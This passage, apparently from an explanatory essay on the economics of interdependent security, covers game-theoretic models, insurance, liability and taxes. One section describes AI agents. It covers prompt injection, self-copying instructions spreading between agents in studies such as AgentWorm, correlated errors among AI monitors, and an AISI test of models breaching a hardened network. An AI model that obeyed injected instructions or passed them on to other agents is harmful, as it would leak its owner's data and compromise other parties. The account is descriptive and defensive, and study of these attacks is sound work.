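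In this example, three sites, A, B and C, would each lose 1,000 if harmed by an attack. An attack on an unprotected site succeeds there half the time, so *pL* is 500. An attack that begins at A also has a 0.2 chance of harming each of the other two sites. That chance is 0.05 for an attack that begins at B and zero for one that begins at C. The attacker pays 90 per attack.

| Site | Total expected damage if attacked unprotected | Cheap protection: cost | Chance attacked | Chance protected | Expensive protection: cost | Chance attacked | Chance protected |
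|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 50 | 10% | 90% | 200 | 40% | 44% |
| B | 600 | 100 | 20% | 85% | 250 | 50% | 17% |
| C | 500 | 150 | 30% | 82% | 300 | 10% | 0% |

With cheap protection, the ratios *c*/(*pL*) are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They sum to 0.6, so the attacker attacks 60 per cent of the time and does nothing the other 40 per cent. The attacker is willing to do either only if an attack does just enough damage on average to cover its cost of 90. A is therefore unprotected 10 per cent of the time, since 10 per cent of 900 is 90.

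With expensive protection, the ratios are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 1.5, so a single attack can't threaten all three sites enough to make them pay. The attacker always attacks, choosing A 40 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for C. C would need a 60 per cent chance of being attacked before protection was worthwhile, so it never buys any. A and B protect themselves just often enough that attacking either does no more damage than attacking C.

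If the ratios sum to exactly one, the attacker always attacks and each site's chance of being attacked still matches its ratio, but many different levels of protection are possible. Adding or removing one site ends this balance.

In a large network the sum will usually be above one, because every site adds to it. If no ratio is below 1 per cent, the attacker will usually concentrate on at most about 100 sites, those where an attack would do the most total damage. The other sites have no protection and don't need any.

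In both versions of the example, the site that can do the most harm to others protects itself most. Chan and colleagues described this as an implicit form of cooperation, although A's owner doesn't care about B or C. The attacker values the damage that an attack on A can spread to B and C, so A has to be protected more often to be no more attractive a target than the others.

This is a fairly weak prediction about behaviour, because in equilibrium A's owner is indifferent between protecting the site and not. The owner's expected costs are the same whether they protect it 90 per cent of the time or 50 per cent. The equilibrium makes more sense as a long-run average, with owners and attackers gradually responding to each other's past choices.

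### Tests on a map of the internet

Chan and colleagues also looked for equilibria on a March 2010 map of the internet, with 27,106 separately run networks and 100,402 one-way links. Here they assumed that protection blocks nearly all transfers. They started from random choices and adjusted them gradually, as Kearns and Ortiz had done for airlines.

In one set of games, every network stood to lose the same amount, and protection cost a thousandth of that. No network bought protection in any equilibrium the method found. The attacker concentrated on about 1,000 networks, giving each roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of being attacked. That is just below the chance of about 0.11 per cent at which protection becomes worthwhile for a network with no outgoing links.

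Most of the likely targets were at the edge of the map, with few or no outgoing links. This pattern may come from the search method rather than from any advantage in attacking such networks. An attack on any unprotected network had the same 90 per cent chance of causing a loss somewhere, and all losses were equal, so with nobody protected the attacker would have gained just as much by attacking a hub.

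When the researchers gave the networks random costs and losses, many bought protection, but how often they did so depended on how precise a solution the researchers required. With a looser standard, most networks either almost always or almost never protected themselves. With a stricter one, the attacker spread its attacks over more targets, and the networks moved towards protecting themselves about half the time. These results are therefore weak evidence of which real networks would invest, especially since only the links between the networks were real.

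The method could find a rough solution in seconds, but at the strictest standard some runs hadn't settled on a solution after 2,000 rounds of one to two seconds each. *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* (2017), a later version of the work, found that a different learning method was faster and more accurate. The paper also proved that an efficient method that works for every network is unlikely to exist once protection can block some transfers.

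### When parties protect themselves too much

In the game with one attack, the attacker can't see who has protection. If the attacker can see this, each party has a reason to appear harder to attack than its neighbours. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) studies when this leads parties to spend more than is best for the group.

In one model, each party chooses its chance of being immune, and more immunity costs more. Immunity protects against infection from any direction, and an infection spreads along every link to any party that isn't immune. If attacks fall at random, identical parties always invest too little, because each ignores the protection it gives to others. If the attacker instead sees their choices and looks for the most damaging place to strike, a party that protects itself better also pushes attacks towards the others, and it ignores that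 harm too.

Acemoglu and colleagues gave an example with two linked parties. Using their cost functions, the chance of immunity that each party would choose can be compared with the best level:

| Situation | Chance of immunity | Cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Attack falls at random, parties decide separately | 59% | about 1% |
| Best for both | 63% | none |
| Attacker chooses, parties decide separately | 71% | about 4% |

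The paper gives 66 per cent for the last row, but its functions imply about 71 per cent. On either figure, the parties invest too much. Each would be willing to cut back if the other did the same, but if only one cuts back, the attacker targets that one.

Parties can invest too much when the attacker can easily single out a target. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that concentrating on one party is difficult, because it requires precise knowledge of everyone's defences. If it is very difficult, the attacker spreads its attacks almost evenly, protection diverts few of them, and the parties invest too little.

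The researchers also stated general conditions under which overinvestment is certain, but no cost function can satisfy them all, because one condition requires the cost of protection to rise so steeply that another can't hold. The example still shows that overinvestment can happen, though how common it is remains unknown.

If the attacker can single out a target for free, there may be no equilibrium in fixed choices. Suppose two parties have no link between them and the attacker always picks the less protected one. At least one party then always has a reason to change its protection. If their protection is equal, either can divert the attack by adding a little more. If it is unequal, the better-protected party can save money by cutting back until it is only just ahead.

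A party's position also matters when the network isn't symmetric. Some parties protect themselves less against a deliberate attacker than against random attacks, because stronger protection would steer the attacker towards a part of the network close to them.

These results help to explain why people have too little reason to buy LoJack but may have too much reason to buy a visible burglar alarm. The alarm can divert thieves to other targets, whereas LoJack can't because it is hidden. An organisation that advertises its defences may likewise gain more from doing so than its partners would like.

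### Separate defenders and a central one

Parties that decide separately can also waste money by spending it in the wrong places. In the three-site example with cheap protection, the owners spend an average of 253 in total and lose another 54 to attacks. A single defender who owned all three sites could announce a slightly higher chance of protection for each, which would make attacks no longer worthwhile. The defender would then spend about 253 and lose nothing. Separate owners can't sustain this, because each would stop paying for protection once the attacks stopped.

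In *Optimal and Game-Theoretic Deployment of Security Investments in Interdependent Assets* (2016), Hota, Clements and colleagues compared defenders acting separately with a central planner who had the same total budget. Each defender owned several assets and chose which links to strengthen. Each unit spent on a link cut the chance of an attack getting through it by 63 per cent. The defenders judged the danger to each asset by the route where an attack was most likely to succeed.

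One case study involved two electricity companies that shared a corporate network and an equipment supplier. With equal budgets, they did almost as well acting separately as under a central planner, but their total expected losses were much higher than necessary when one had a far larger budget than the other.

Suppose two companies each have one entrance to a shared network, and an attacker who gets through either can harm both. An attack on an undefended entrance succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If each company spends 2 units on its own entrance, that falls to about 12 per cent. If one company has all 4 units and spends them on its own entrance, the risk there falls to less than 2 per cent, but the attacker uses the other entrance and still succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The richer company would do better to spend 2 of its units on its neighbour's entrance.

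Hota and colleagues found the same in their case study. When the companies could defend each other's assets, the richer one had a selfish reason to do so, and total losses fell. The benefit was greatest when the budgets were most unequal. In a second case study, of solar panels and electric vehicles connected to a power grid, the gap between separate and central planning was also largest when budgets were unequal.

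Each defender had a fixed budget and gained nothing by leaving money unspent, so the study can't show whether separate defenders would spend too much or too little in total. It also leaves out displacement between assets, because the worst attack on each asset is calculated separately. The attacker can switch to an easier route but never has to give up one target to attack another. The comparison therefore measures only the loss from putting money in the wrong places, in two networks whose links had randomly chosen chances of attack.

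### An attacker who knows how the defender learns

Randomising protection works only if the attacker can't predict or influence the choice. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, published in December 2025, examines a single defender who learns from experience. Both sides see which of three assets are compromised, but the attacker also knows the defender's learning rule and sees the defender's every action.

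The defender uses Q-learning, which keeps a score for each possible action in each situation. After each round, the defender updates the score of the action it took, and it chooses actions with higher scores more often. An attacker who knows this rule and the history of earlier rounds can calculate the same scores, and therefore how likely the defender is to guard each asset. The attacker can also plan ahead, for example by attacking one asset until the defender favours guarding it and then switching to another.

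In simulations, this attacker did considerably better than one that used ordinary Q-learning. It also did better than an attacker with the same knowledge that took the largest immediate gain each time, so part of its advantage came from planning around how the defender would learn, not only from predicting the next move.

Making the defender act more randomly reduced the attacker's advantage from knowing the defender's learning rule, but increased the attacker's total gains. A more random defender is harder to manipulate but guards the right asset less often.

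The defender in Letchford and Vorobeychik's method avoids this weakness by fixing its probabilities in advance, so a misleading pattern of attacks can't change them. But a defender without the estimates this method needs may have to learn from the attacks.

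## What changes when AI agents are among the connected parties?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks using tools such as email, files and payment systems. A company might use one to read a supplier's quotation, check it against a budget and place the order.

AI agents link their owners' risks because they act on messages and documents from one another. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, so if a supplier's quote contains a sentence telling the agent to send back its company's price list, the agent may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), agents typically trust each other's messages and don't filter them, so an agent that accepts a malicious instruction can pass it on during ordinary work.

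AI agents can also share a risk without any contact between them, because many run on the same model. Wording that fools one company's agent will probably fool others that use that model, much as a flaw in one lock design exposes every house that uses it.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Research from 2024 showed that a malicious instruction can make an agent repeat it to other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits the Morris II study with showing that this could cause worm-like cascades in AI applications. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes two other studies. In Prompt Infection, a compromised agent copied the instruction to the agents connected to it. In Agent Smith, which simulated up to a million agents, the attack spread through an image that agents stored in memory and shared.

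Newer experiments use more realistic systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an attack on a widely used type of agent software, run on an isolated private network. One message was enough to infect an agent, and the infection persisted and spread from agent to agent over as many as five steps without further help. The attack weakened as it spread, mainly because the models reworded the text and lost some of its meaning.

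This weakening may not stop an outbreak. Suppose each message has a 40 per cent chance of infecting its reader. The infection then has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through all five steps of a given chain. But if every infected agent writes to three others, it infects 1.2 of them on average, and the outbreak can keep growing until the wording has degraded too far.

The shape of the network also affects how problems spread between AI agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured how many other agents each affected agent went on to affect, on average. The figure was 0.86 in a ring and 1.21 in a network with hubs. Spread can sustain itself when the figure is above 1, which happened only in the network with hubs. The experiment tracked false claims rather than instructions that copy themselves, but the pattern fits the earlier result that hubs make infections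 harder to eliminate. A defence that adapted to the amount of spread kept the figure below 1 in every network tested.

Cleaning an infected agent may not be enough, because many agents reload notes from files when they restart, and an instruction left in one of those files can return later. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* found that letting an agent read can be more dangerous than letting it write, whereas traditional security concentrates on who may change a file.

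The simplest defence is to warn agents about self-propagating instructions. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread among agents, found that adding such a warning to an agent's standing orders gave somewhat general protection. Stronger versions of Anthropic's Claude tended to behave as if they already had the warning. In a mixed network, such agents would break some chains of transmission, as vaccinated people do.

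Isolation worked better in the *AgentWorm* tests. Running agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what they can reach, stopped the attack completely. The software already included this option, yet almost none of the public configurations surveyed used effective controls. A sandbox may make an agent less useful to its owner while much of the benefit goes to others, which would explain the under-protection. But some owners may not have known about the option, and a survey of settings can't distinguish between these explanations.

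### A hijacked AI tool at Binance

In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The attack had begun in June. The hackers gained control of two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, and used a third engineer's computer to take the money, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

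Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that on 20 October the attacker also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Like cPGuard, the tool was presumably useful to an intruder because of the access it needed to work.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterwards that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees' "vibe coding", or having an AI write software from a plain description. Segal thought only the use of the victim's own AI was new. The other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused passwords and an overly broad permission to deploy software, did not require AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will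 survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expected AI to make such attacks much worse soon.

Segal's account is the most specific, and it gives little evidence that AI caused the theft. Zhao was talking about hacking in general, and blaming AI also draws attention away from Binance's permissions. Segal has a commercial interest too, since his company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls. The AI tool may have mattered more than his list suggests if one of the two computers reached with it was the one used for the theft.

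### Many agents, one model

Suppose 100 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of having an agent compromised. If they use unrelated models, about one company will be compromised in an average year, and it is practically impossible for all 100 to be compromised in the same year. If they share a model and every compromise comes from a flaw in it, the average is still one a year, but all 100 are compromised together about once a century, and adding more companies that use the same model doesn't spread this risk.

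*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that a shared model also attracts attackers, because the gain from compromising it grows with the number of users. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from each company harmed. Attacking one company costs 1, and attacking the shared model costs 500. Attacking the model is the better choice once more than 50 companies use it. A company that adopts a popular model therefore makes it a slightly better target, which raises the risk to everyone already using it. Spending more on the model's defences raises the threshold, so a popular model isn't necessarily more dangerous.

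Using a different model from everyone else doesn't remove all the shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents may rely more on each other's judgement in a crisis, and could then make the same mistake even if their models have nothing in common. A compromised agent can also persuade others through ordinary conversation, so separating companies' computer systems doesn't fully separate their agents.

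The same problem affects AI systems that monitor other agents. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a model, averaging the outputs of 100 monitors still leaves about half the error variance of a single monitor. With independent monitors, it would leave 1 per cent.

### Attacks are getting cheaper faster than repairs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest test so far, which used a network with strong defences and no planted way in. The network belonged to a fictional research company and had separate areas for office work, management and research. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain control of the research area without human help.

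OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network as recently as April 2026.

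The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- One of the Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer defences.

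The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The result therefore shows what these models can do against good but unattended defences, but it doesn't estimate *p*, which also depends on how often attackers try. Specialists designed and reviewed this network, yet the router mistake left an edge that they didn't know about.

Cheaper attacks should lead defenders to protect themselves more. In the three-site game with cheap protection, if an attack cost 9 instead of 90, the sites would be unprotected 1 to 2 per cent of the time instead of 10 to 18, and their average spending would rise from 253 to about 295. The attacker wouldn't attack more often, because the frequency of attacks in that game depends on what protection costs the sites.

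Defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses, but they also have to fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives security researchers access to its strongest models for this purpose. By 2 November it had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in a public register. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck sorted the register's entries, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the result:

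| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

About 4 per cent of the 5,276 distinct flaws were therefore marked as fixed. Many had been added to the register only since September, so their maintainers had had little time to fix them. But even if every fix were for one of the roughly 2,700 older entries, only 8 per cent of those would be fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the register covers only open-source software. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products, so these figures probably understate what the programme has achieved.

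Checking the reports takes time as well. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34, of which 19 were not security flaws.

AI has made it much easier to find possible flaws in shared programs, but maintainers still have to check them and write the repairs. This worsens an existing externality, in which a maintainer who repairs a shared program protects everyone who uses it but receives only a small part of the benefit.

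AI can write repairs too, though not yet reliably for difficult flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complex flaws. Both models seldom closed every known way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the program worked. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may do better, and routine repairs could already be easier to automate, since the researchers chose hard cases.

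### How AI changes the incentive to protect

In the airline model with two parties, protection is worth *pL*(1 − *q*) to a party whose neighbour has none. AI could raise *p*, by making direct attacks more common or more successful, and *q*, by making compromises spread more easily. The following figures are a calculation from the model with a loss of 1,000, not measurements:

| | *p* | *q* | Critical cost if the neighbour is unprotected | Highest cost at which both gain if both protect |
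|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80 | 280 |
| Higher direct risk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 160 | 360 |
| Easier spread | 0.1 | 0.3 | 70 | 370 |
| Twice as many attacks of every kind | 0.2 | 0.4 | 120 | 520 |

Each party has more reason to protect itself when the direct risk rises, while easier spread reduces that incentive. The last row is probably the most realistic for a general increase in attacks, which would raise both *p* and *q*. Each party would then pay more for protection than before, but the gap between that amount and what the protection is worth to the pair doubles from 200 to 400.

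At realistic risks, the direct effect is far larger. Doubling *p* doubles the value of protection, whereas raising *q* from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000 reduces it by only 0.05 per cent.

A shared model can change this conclusion. Suppose two companies run agents on the same model, and *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, as for the two flats. Each company can pay for checks that stop direct attacks but not malicious instructions from its partner's agent. If attacks on the two companies are independent, the checks are worth 200 to a company if its partner has them and 180 if not, the same as the sprinkler was.

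Now suppose every attack exploits a flaw in the shared model, so it hits both companies or neither. If neither has the checks, each loses an average of 200, because its partner's agent passes on a compromise only when the company has already suffered one. If one company buys the checks, it still loses an average of 100 through its partner, so the checks are worth only 100.

In this case, the critical cost is generally (*p* − *q*)*L*, provided *q* is no larger than *p*. With *p* at 2 in 1,000 and *q* at 1 in 1,000, a careless partner would still halve the value of the checks. When attacks are independent, the same partner reduces that value by only 0.1 per cent. So even when attacks are rare, a neighbour's carelessness can seriously discourage protection if both parties share a weakness and protection doesn't stop what the neighbour passes on.

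### A theorem about under-investment

Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, prove that connected institutions will spend too little on prevention if each decides alone. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Each firm chooses what share of the attacks that would start with it to prevent, and each extra unit of prevention costs more than the one before.
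- A compromise can travel along every path in the network, and its strength falls by the same factor at each step.
- Spread is weak enough that the total number of compromises stays finite.
- Losses add up, so a firm that suffers two compromises loses twice as much.

Suppose two linked firms each face an average of 0.1 attacks a year, each compromise costs the firm it hits 1,000, and half of all compromises pass to the other firm. A compromise that starts at firm A reaches B half the time, returns to A a quarter of the time, and so on. These chances add up to an average of 1.33 losses at A and 0.67 at B.

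When A decides how much to prevent, it counts only the 1.33, but it would have to count all 2 to make the best choice for the pair. If preventing a share *s* of attacks costs 200*s*², each firm prevents a third of them when deciding alone, although preventing half would be best. Each firm's total cost is then about 156 instead of 150.

The general result has the same form. When no firm reaches the limit of preventing every attack, each firm's own choice and the best choice are:

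own choice = (*w*λ₀/κ) × losses at the firm itself

best choice = (*w*λ₀/κ) × losses at all firms

Here *w* is the cost of a compromise, λ₀ is the rate of attacks on an unprotected firm, and κ measures how quickly the cost of prevention rises. The losses are average numbers per attack that starts at the firm. The shortfall is therefore largest at the firms whose compromises do the most harm to others, and disappears if no compromise can spread.

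Nagaraj and Lee take the externality from Kunreuther and Heal, and prevention in their theorem has the same limits as baggage screening. The difference they emphasise is that a firm's best choice in their model doesn't depend on what the others do, so there is no better equilibrium for a few leading firms to bring about.

The contrast with Kunreuther and Heal is smaller than this suggests, because their airlines also face a prisoner's dilemma over a wide range of costs. The difference comes from the assumption that losses add up, as with acid rain. If a compromise could ruin a firm only once, its neighbours' choices would again affect its own decision, and a flaw in a shared model could make that effect large. In the example with two companies and a shared flaw, any price between 100 and 200 gives two equilibria, so persuading one company to pay could lead the other to pay too.

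Nobody has tested the theorem on real data. Nagaraj and Lee used illustrative numbers to simulate an artificial network of 200 firms, and confirmed that their formulas match a direct calculation of the best choices. By their figures, firms deciding alone would prevent about 13 per cent of attacks on average, when about 43 per cent would be best. Moving every firm to its best level cut expected harm by 39 per cent and total cost, including the extra spending on prevention, by about 14 per cent.

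The theorem would apply equally to firms without any AI, so AI agents would matter by changing its inputs. If they doubled the number of attacks, the share of attacks each firm chooses to prevent and the best share to prevent would both double, until they reached the limit. If they raised the chance of spread between the two firms in the example from 50 to 70 per cent, each firm would prevent 49 per cent of attacks instead of 33, because more compromises would come back to it. But the best level would rise further, from 50 to 83 per cent.

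## Which policies make parties pay for the risk they pass on?

An airline that doesn't screen its bags saves the whole cost of screening, while other airlines bear part of the resulting risk. A government, insurer or court can make the airline pay for some of that risk, or a rule can require it to screen. Kunreuther and Heal considered most of these remedies in 2002, and later researchers have tested the limits of each.

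### Taxes and subsidies

Suppose the government charges an airline a tax *t* for every trip it makes without screening. If no other airline screens, screening is worth *p*(*L* − *X*) to the airline, its critical cost, and avoiding the tax makes it worth *t* more. As Kunreuther and Heal showed, the airline will then screen if:

*t* > *c* − *p*(*L* − *X*)

The minimum tax is therefore the cost of screening minus the critical cost. With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 95, the minimum tax for two airlines is 95 − 80 = 15. For ten airlines, *X* is about 183, so the minimum tax is about 13.3.

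Once every airline screens, *X* is zero and the minimum tax falls to *c* − *pL*. Whether the tax can end at that point depends on the cost of screening:

| Cost of screening | Tax that makes two airlines start | Tax that keeps them screening |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15 | none |
| 150 | 70 | 50 |
| 250 | 170 | 150 |

When screening costs 95, it is an equilibrium for both airlines to screen, so the government can drop the tax once both are doing so. When screening costs 150 or 250, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma, and both would stop screening as soon as the tax ended.

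At realistic levels of risk, a temporary tax would rarely be enough. In the earlier example where screening was worth $100 a trip, the range of costs with two equilibria was only two thousandths of a cent wide. At costs above that range, up to about $300, the tax would have to be permanent. A temporary tax is more promising when parties share a weakness, as with the two companies whose agents ran on the same model, because two equilibria then exist over a much wider range of costs.

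To set the minimum tax, the government has to know what screening costs. Alternatively, it could charge each airline for the expected harm to others, which is 200 a trip if the other airline screens. An airline that could screen for 150 would then screen. One with a cost of 400 would pay the tax instead, which is the right choice because its screening would prevent only 300 in total losses. But this tax depends on *q*, which nobody can estimate well from known incidents.

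La studied this kind of tax in large networks. He proved that if each firm's costs include the harm it causes others, there is only one equilibrium (under a mild technical condition), and it has the lowest total cost, so firms can't get stuck in a worse one. He considered measuring the harm a key difficulty.

A subsidy of 15 gives an airline the same incentive as a tax of 15, but it uses public money, while a tax that works costs the government nothing. In their Brookings brief with Orszag, Kunreuther and Heal thought that Congress was unlikely to pass such a tax and that subsidies would add to the deficit. Subsidising only a critical coalition, where one exists, would cost less.

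Subsidies do harm when protection only diverts attackers to someone else. In the earlier example, each burglar alarm saved its owner 200 at the neighbour's expense. A tax of just over 200 per alarm would stop both neighbours from buying one and leave both better off.

### Why an insurer ignores other insurers' clients

An insurer can reward protection with a lower premium. If airline B screens, airline A's screening saves A's insurer 100 a trip, so the insurer can afford a discount of at most 100. A's screening also saves B's insurer 200, but A's insurer gets none of that. An airline's insurer normally pays for the airline's losses no matter who caused them, partly because the cause is hard to establish.

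A single insurer covering both airlines would save the full 300 and could offer A a much larger discount. If neither airline screened, the insurer would expect to pay 560 in claims, so it would gain by paying both to screen at any cost below 280 each. Kunreuther and Heal understated this when they wrote that such an insurer would lead everyone to invest as long as *c* is less than *pL*, which is 100 here.

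A monopoly insurer could also overcharge its clients, but La describes a model by Hofmann in which it does better for the group than competing insurers. It might reach the best outcome by charging different clients different premiums. In a model by Zhao and others, a company that runs security for many firms also takes account of the harm its clients cause one another, but firms choose to hire it only when there are few firms.

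Insurance can also weaken protection. If Anna pays a fixed premium for full cover, she has no financial reason to install a sprinkler, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers also face adverse selection, since people at high risk are the keenest to buy cover and insurers can't always identify them. Lelarge and Bolot, whose work La also summarises, found that insurance can encourage protection if there is no moral hazard, but didn't explain how to remove it. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a review of cyber-insurance models, found that in most of them insurance adds no incentive for protection, and firms may buy it instead of protecting themselves. The review suggests that fines and rebates, compulsory insurance or minimum security spending may be necessary.

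Real insurers do more than these models assume. In *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a market review for the Bank for International Settlements, Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) report that many insurers began to require measures such as multi-factor login and barriers within networks after ransomware losses rose. They cite studies in which insurance improved clients' security, but their interviews suggested that clients who exceed the insurer's minimum get little reward for it.

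Insurance also covers too few firms to solve the problem alone. In North America and Europe, 60 to 70 per cent of large companies buy cyber insurance, but only 10 to 20 per cent of small and medium-sized ones do. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that about 99 per cent of cyber losses are uninsured. That figure is rough, since estimates of total annual losses range from $1 trillion to over $10 trillion.

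### Losses that hit many clients at once

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the danger that one event will produce claims from many clients. An insurer that covered the 100 companies in the earlier example, which all ran agents on one model, would receive all their claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but can't easily price the failure of an AI provider that many clients use.

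*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) models claims from a cloud outage separately from ordinary claims, because a group of clients can look diversified in normal years even if they all depend on one cloud company. Its estimates are uncertain because reliable data on large outages is scarce.

Insurers respond mainly by limiting what they will pay. According to Currat and colleagues, they use caps, exclusions and lower limits for certain kinds of loss, and test whether they could survive events such as a major cloud outage. Cover for a supplier's failure isn't standard and often applies only to suppliers named in the policy. Many policies also exclude failures of power grids or undersea cables.

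Insurers disagree about whether to exclude certain causes or limit how much they pay. A lawyer explained in Commercial Risk's *Cyber coverage narrows as insurers look to limit cat exposures* that Lloyd's of London excludes state-backed attacks, while Chubb relies mostly on limits and deductibles, though it also excludes cyber war. Global Finance points out that a widespread attack would probably come from a state, so insurers might owe the least for the most damaging event. NotPetya was such an attack. Merck's property insurers argued that a war exclusion applied to it, but New Jersey courts rejected the argument.

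Competition, however, has recently led some insurers to widen their cover for suppliers' failures as prices fell, which increases accumulation risk, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*. Insurers pass much of this risk to their own insurers, called reinsurers, which received between half and three-quarters of cyber premiums from 2022 to 2024. Other investors take very little of it. As of mid-July, the only new cyber catastrophe bond of 2026 was a $35 million bond covering major cloud outages.

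These measures help insurers survive a large shared loss, but they don't charge a supplier for the harm its failure would do to others. They may put some indirect pressure on suppliers, because clients that aren't insured against a supplier's failure have more reason to choose their suppliers carefully.

### Liability and the problem of proof

If airline A had to compensate airline B for every bomb it passed on, failing to screen would cost A another 200 a trip when B screens, so A would screen at any cost up to 300. But B would have to prove that the bomb came from A, so A may expect to pay for only some of the losses. If screening costs 150, A will screen only if it expects to pay for more than a quarter of the losses it causes B.

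This proof can be hard to find. After the Pan Am bombing, investigators needed a lot of forensic work to identify the suitcase that held the bomb. Proof can be easier to find with computers. For example, investigators traced the fake cPGuard updates to one supplier's storage. But a company whose password has leaked from several suppliers may never learn which leak an attacker used.

In 2002 Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a party had to pay for another's losses because it hadn't invested in protection. They cited an old New York rule under which someone who carelessly set fire to a building owed damages to its owner, but not to the owners of other buildings the fire spread to.

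American courts have since disagreed about whether banks can sue retailers for losses from data breaches. After hackers stole card details from Target in 2013, a federal judge let banks' claims against the retailer proceed, and Target settled for about $39 million. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected similar claims against the grocery chain Schnuck Markets, ruling that the banks couldn't use negligence law to recover more than their contracts allowed.

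Even when it is clear where the harm started, the parties may still dispute whether anyone was careless and how much the contract requires them to pay. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at Delta Air Lines. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed much of Delta's lawsuit to go ahead, although CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited what it owed.

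The EU has eased the burden of proof on victims in some cases. In December 2023 its Court of Justice ruled that when hackers steal personal data, the organisation that held the data must prove that its security was appropriate.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this approach to software. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects, including weak security and missing security updates, even if they weren't careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a hacker exploited the flaw.

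But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for harm such as injury or damage to private property and data. So it wouldn't help a parts maker that lost orders because a carmaker's computers were down, or a company whose servers installed a malicious update.

### Can the parties pay each other?

Parties that benefit from someone else's protection could help pay for it. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) proved that no system of payments can guarantee all three of these outcomes in every network: every party invests the best amount for the group, every party joins voluntarily, and the system doesn't lose money.

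One of their proofs uses a star network. Suppose a hub and nine other firms would each lose 1,000 without protection. Each unit of protection costs 100 and cuts a firm's remaining risk by 63 per cent. The hub's protection helps all ten firms, while protection at any other firm helps only that firm and the hub.

If the hub considers only its own losses, it spends 230, and every firm then expects to lose 100. The group does best if the hub spends 461, which cuts each firm's expected loss to 10. This raises the hub's total cost from 330 to 471, so the hub will agree only if the others pay it at least 140.

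Each of the other firms gains 90 from the better plan, so they could easily afford this. But if one of them refuses to join, the hub and the remaining eight will still want almost as much protection. The firm that stays out then expects to lose 11.1 instead of 10, so it will pay no more than about 1.1 to join. Nine such payments raise only 10, leaving the system 130 short.

Naghizadeh and Liu compared two payment systems, which give the following results in this example:

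| | Hub's total cost | Total cost to each other firm | Organiser's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, each decides alone | 330 | 100 | none |
| Externality mechanism | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Pivotal mechanism | −340 (a gain) | 10.5 | −805 |
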